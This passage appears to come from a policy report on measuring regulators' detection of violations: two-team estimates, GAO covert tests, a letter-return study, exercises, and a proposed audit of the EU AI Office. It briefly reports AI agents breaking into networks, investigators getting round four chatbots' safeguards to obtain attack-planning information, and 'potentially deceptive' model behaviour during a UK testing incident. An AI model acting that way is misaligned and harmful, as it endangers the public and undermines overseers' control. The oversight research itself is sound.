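Step 2 is the weak point because both teams tend to find the easiest violations to spot. Suppose there are really 100 violations, of which 20 are easy to find.

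| | Easy to find | Hard to find | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Regulator finds | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Second team finds | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Both find | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The formula now gives 12 × 20 / 8 = 30 violations and a detection rate of 40%, but the true rate is 12%. Violations that neither team could find do not affect the estimate, so adding another thousand would still give 30.

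When the teams share blind spots, the estimate is a minimum for the number of violations and a maximum for the detection rate. When the teams specialise, the formula overestimates the number of violations. For example, a regulator that follows up complaints about large employers will find few of the same violations as a second team that concentrates on small ones. Having both teams check the same randomly chosen companies reduces this problem. Shared blind spots are harder to remove, but it helps if the teams use different methods, such as the regulator reading companies' documents while the second team tests their software.

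Small numbers make the estimate fragile. With an overlap of 4 instead of 6, the estimate would be 60 violations, and with 8 it would be 30. False alarms can also distort it. If 5 of the second team's 20 findings turned out not to be violations, and the regulator had reported none of those 5, the estimate would fall from 40 to 30. Someone therefore has to rule on disputed findings before the estimate is calculated.

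The New York results are too limited for the formula because the department found only one problem. But if all 17 of the auditors' findings were real violations, the department caught at most one of them, or about 6%.

### Planting violations

In a *covert test*, investigators commit or fake a violation and see whether the regulator notices. They know how many violations they planted, so the detection rate for that kind of violation is the share the regulator catches. This calculation doesn't require assuming that two teams worked independently.

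GAO has tested the controls on radioactive material in this way for almost 20 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the states it authorises issue licences to organisations that need such material, for example to treat cancer. GAO was concerned that terrorists could use the material in a "dirty bomb", which scatters it with ordinary explosives.

| Reported in | What GAO's investigators did | Result |
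|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Applied for a licence for a bogus company with only a postal box | Licence granted within a month |
| 2016 | Applied for three bogus companies with empty rented premises | One licence granted, two refused |
| 2022 | Ordered material with forged licences | Two orders succeeded, one failed |

The Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting* reported that in the first test, nobody at the NRC checked whether the company was genuine, and an official helped the investigators fill in the form. The NRC then told its staff and the states to visit unknown applicants before licensing them. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes three tests of these visits. In two, the officials who visited asked enough questions to stop the application. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances without looking closely at key parts of the fictitious business.

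A questionnaire could not have distinguished these cases, because all three offices could truthfully have said that they visited unknown applicants. The offices differed in what officials did during the visit.

The third round tested a later step, the sale. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators sent a forged licence to two vendors, paid their invoices and refused delivery so that the material was returned safely. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that the investigators had set up five shell companies, and that a third order failed because the licence was identified as fraudulent. These purchases mainly tested the system for checking licences, not the officials who issue them.

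The test exposed a weakness that the regulator has known about for years and not fixed. GAO recommended that vendors check these licences with the regulator. NRC staff drafted a rule, but the commissioners could not agree on it in March 2024 and had taken no further action by March 2026.

GAO has also tested health insurance subsidies using fictitious applicants. Its *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the federal insurance marketplace approved all four applicants for 2024. Some got cover even though GAO sent none of the documents the marketplace had asked for. Of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, 18 still had subsidised cover that September, at a cost of over $10,000 a month.

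GAO warns that these results cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled. They show that a fake applicant can get through, but not how many actual applications are fraudulent. Covert tests measure only how often violations like the planted ones are detected, not how many violations occur. With few attempts, even the measured rate is imprecise. One success in three attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

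### Timing an ordinary request

Testers can also run a *service test*, in which they send a public body a routine request and record what happens. This does not require them to fake a crime.

In the largest example, *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) mailed ten letters to each of 159 countries between December 2010 and February 2011. Each envelope had a real city and, where one existed, a real postcode, but an invented business and street. An international agreement obliges all of these countries to return such letters, and the sender's country pays for their return. The researchers invented the streets because they couldn't have distinguished a letter delivered to a real address from one thrown away.

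The researchers waited a year after the last posting. On average, 59% of the letters came back, but only 35% of all the letters sent came back within 90 days. High-income countries returned 85% of letters and low-income countries 32%. All ten letters sent to the Czech Republic came back, in 52 days on average, and none came back from Russia.

Chong and colleagues chose this task because surveys about the quality of government mix several things together. A business owner may rate a government's efficiency low because they dislike its policies or have had to pay bribes. In this task, officials couldn't demand a bribe from an American professor who wasn't there, and politicians had nothing to gain from losing the letter. The share of letters returned still correlated moderately with the ratings, at 0.56 with one rating of bureaucratic quality and −0.63 with a survey measure of red tape.

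Differences in postal capacity (staff, letter boxes and postcode technology) explained only about 30% of the variation between countries in letters returned per postal worker. Countries where experts said that skill and merit decided who got public jobs did better with the same resources. If the same is true of regulators, the number of inspectors is not enough to judge the quality of their inspections.

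The country scores are rough because each is based on only ten letters. For a country that really returns half its letters, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points. The scores also depend on whether the measure counts all returned letters or only those returned by a deadline. In the data published by Chong and colleagues, Britain returned 90% of its letters and Canada returned all of them, but only 20% of the British letters arrived within 90 days, against 90% of the Canadian ones. Similarly, a regulator that eventually answers every complaint could score well or badly depending on whether the test sets a deadline.

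According to DLA Piper, New York's auditors tested AI oversight by calling the city's 311 information line with questions about hiring software. They found that 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. If real callers fared the same, the department would have heard from only one in four, which is another reason to doubt that few complaints meant few problems.

### Exercises and reviews of real events

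Some failures occur only when several people or organisations have to act together. In a *simulation exercise*, organisers invent an event, send messages about it to the staff who would handle it and watch what they do.

Suppose that at 4.50 on a Friday afternoon, a developer reports that its AI agents have got into a hospital's network. The duty officer needs to find someone who can read the technical logs, the legal team has to decide whether the regulator can demand more logs, and somebody has to tell the health authorities. Each team may have a plan and could truthfully say so on a questionnaire. But an exercise might show that the report waits until Monday because each team thinks another is responsible for the first phone call.

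Cybersecurity specialists argue that government agencies should test their readiness through exercises. *Train as you fight* (2026), an opinion piece by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that checklists and response plans are not enough to expose blind spots. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), also an opinion piece, argues that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. Neither article measures how much better exercises predict a real response than checklists or assessments do. Organisers can also make an exercise so easy that everyone passes.

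In an *after-action review*, staff ask the same questions about a real event. They reconstruct it from messages, call records and logs, and compare what they did with what they had planned. A regulator that did this for the AI break-ins of 2026 could establish when it first heard of each one, from whom, and what it did that day. People tend to remember a response as more orderly than it was, and these records would correct that. But the method covers only events that somebody discovered, and officials who expect blame will write a cautious review. An outside chair with access to the records would help with the second problem.

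In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. It recommends that companies run drills covering detection, response, recovery and reporting, and that they notify the government of incidents. A drill inside a company doesn't test how the government receives those notifications, and no AI regulator appears to have published the results of an exercise that did.

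### Adapting the tests to AI

The nearest equivalent of GAO's bogus licence applications would be a non-compliant filing. Under Local Law 144, for instance, testers could set up a small employer, advertise a job and publish a bias audit that leaves out a required ratio. If they did this 20 times with different defects, they would learn which ones the department notices and how long it takes. The delay matters because an employer may screen thousands of applicants before the department notices a defect.

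Incident reports can be used to test how quickly a regulator responds. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the European Commission published a template for the reports in November 2025. The test would record when the incident began, when the company discovered it, when the company reported it and when the regulator first acted. The regulator controls only the time between the report and its first action, so judging it by the whole period would blame it for the company's slowness. For example, Anthropic took months to notice Anthropic's earliest break-ins.

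For evaluations of AI models, a repeat audit means that a second institute tests the same model without seeing the first one's results. Differences between the two sets of results are hard to interpret, because testing an AI agent involves many choices, such as which tools the agent has and how many attempts it gets. In July 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, published its third joint testing exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that small changes in an evaluation's design can significantly change its results. These exercises aimed to improve testing methods and did not score the institutes.

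Having each institute run both tests would help to show why their results differ. Suppose institute A finds that a model completes 30% of a set of tasks, while institute B, with its own version, finds 50%. If A then runs B's version and gets 49%, the difference comes from the tests. If A still gets 30%, it comes from how the two institutes run them, and at least one may be missing something.

AI researchers have also run blind exercises in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams, who are not told what it is, look for it. The same format could test the staff of a safety institute.

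GAO has begun covert AI testing, but it has tested companies rather than a regulator. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that investigators got around the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. This shows that companies' safeguards can fail. The tests would also provide evidence about oversight if investigators checked whether any public body had already found the weakness.

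### Objections to direct tests

Officials may game a measure once their budget or reputation depends on it. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied this in the English health service in 2006. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" recorded times to bring them under the limit. Similarly, an AI regulator with a deadline for answering incident reports could meet it with automatic replies and not read the reports until a month later.

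Covert tests are harder to game than targets. If staff cannot tell a planted filing from a real one, the surest way to pass is to check every filing properly. Delaying publication of the results and changing the planted defects each year would preserve this advantage. Staff could still concentrate on filings and neglect work that nobody tests, such as looking for companies that never file.

The tests described here were small. New York's auditors rechecked 32 cases, and GAO created 20 fictitious identities for its work on health subsidies. Small samples are enough to reveal a large failure, but not to compare two competent regulators. Planted cases take up inspectors' time. Ten a year would be about 4% of the work of an agency that completes 240 audits annually.

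**Legality.** Sending false documents to a regulator is usually an offence, so testers need legal authority or the agreement of the agency's leadership. Legal authority may not be enough. When GAO reviewed how six agencies had protected their data from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, agencies withheld records and two of them challenged GAO's power to investigate. GAO could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). A legislature that wants direct tests should give testers a right to records and protection from prosecution in the regulator's founding law.

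Testers can't observe how regulators respond to a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, but they can measure the steps a response would depend on. Suppose a warning has to reach the regulator, someone must recognise it as serious, an expert must confirm it, and the regulator must then order the company to stop. If each step works 80% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 41% of the time. An official who saw that each step usually worked could easily think the chain was much more reliable than it is.

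The steps may still all fail together in a real emergency, for instance because they all need the same few experts. A new kind of danger may also require a step that nobody thought to include. Scores from the external health evaluations were also more informative about familiar diseases than about COVID-19.

The second team can be wrong, biased or careless. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body with strong technical staff, had an accident with the systems it was testing. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that the institute described "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models during the incident, which it disclosed in August.

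There is no final tester whom everyone can trust, but not all the methods need one. The two-team estimate does not assume that either team is correct, and a third party can review disputed findings. Planted flaws can test auditors as well as regulators. The institute's disclosure is also some evidence in its favour, because the event was embarrassing and outsiders might not have found out about it.

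### A design for the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office would be a suitable place to try these methods together. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, as The Next Web reported. Its record is therefore short, and legislators who want to know how well it copes have mostly had to rely on what the Commission tells them.

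The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, could run the four-part study over a year with technical staff borrowed from a safety institute outside the EU.

*Resource counts.* The Commission has told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The auditors would use personnel files and case records to find out how many of the 40 have tested a model in the past year, how many posts are vacant, and how often the Office has demanded information or access to a model since August 2026.

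In a repeat audit, the borrowed specialists would examine 20 developers' filings that the Office had already reviewed, without seeing its conclusions, and repeat one of its model evaluations. After a panel ruled on disputed findings, the auditors would calculate the two-team estimate and publish it as a maximum detection rate.

The auditors could test reviewers covertly by altering copies of genuine filings, with the agreement of the Office's director, and putting 20 of them into the reviewers' queue. They would use genuine filings because so few companies fall under these rules that staff would notice an invented one. Each copy would contain one known fault, such as a missing test result or a risk assessment for an older version of the model. The auditors would intercept any letter to the company, so no company would have to lie or learn which faults get through. They would also submit several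 invented incident reports, some at weekends, and time the response.

Interviewers would speak to managers and reviewers separately, before anyone knew the results. They would ask each person which work the staff leave undone and how many of 20 faulty filings they would expect the Office to catch. To avoid revealing the test, interviewers would ask the second question among others, and only after the last altered copy had gone through.

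| Part | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Resource counts | Whether the Office has the people and powers it is said to have | Whether it uses them well |
| Repeat audits | What reviewers miss in real filings | Faults that both teams miss |
| Covert tests | The detection rate for known faults, and the response time | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Interviews | Why cases fail, and what staff never get to | How many violations the Office misses |

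The parts of the assessment would be most useful where their results differ. If the Office had filled its posts but caught only 6 of the 20 planted faults, hiring more people would probably not be the first remedy. Hiring might be the first remedy if reviewers caught 16 but took seven months.

The interviews would also let auditors compare insiders' estimates with the measured result, which no survey of AI regulators has made possible so far. Suppose the reviewers caught 12 of the 20, a rate of 60% with a margin of error of about 21 points. If managers had predicted 18 and reviewers 11, legislators would have good reason to give the reviewers' estimates more weight on related questions that the auditors could not test.
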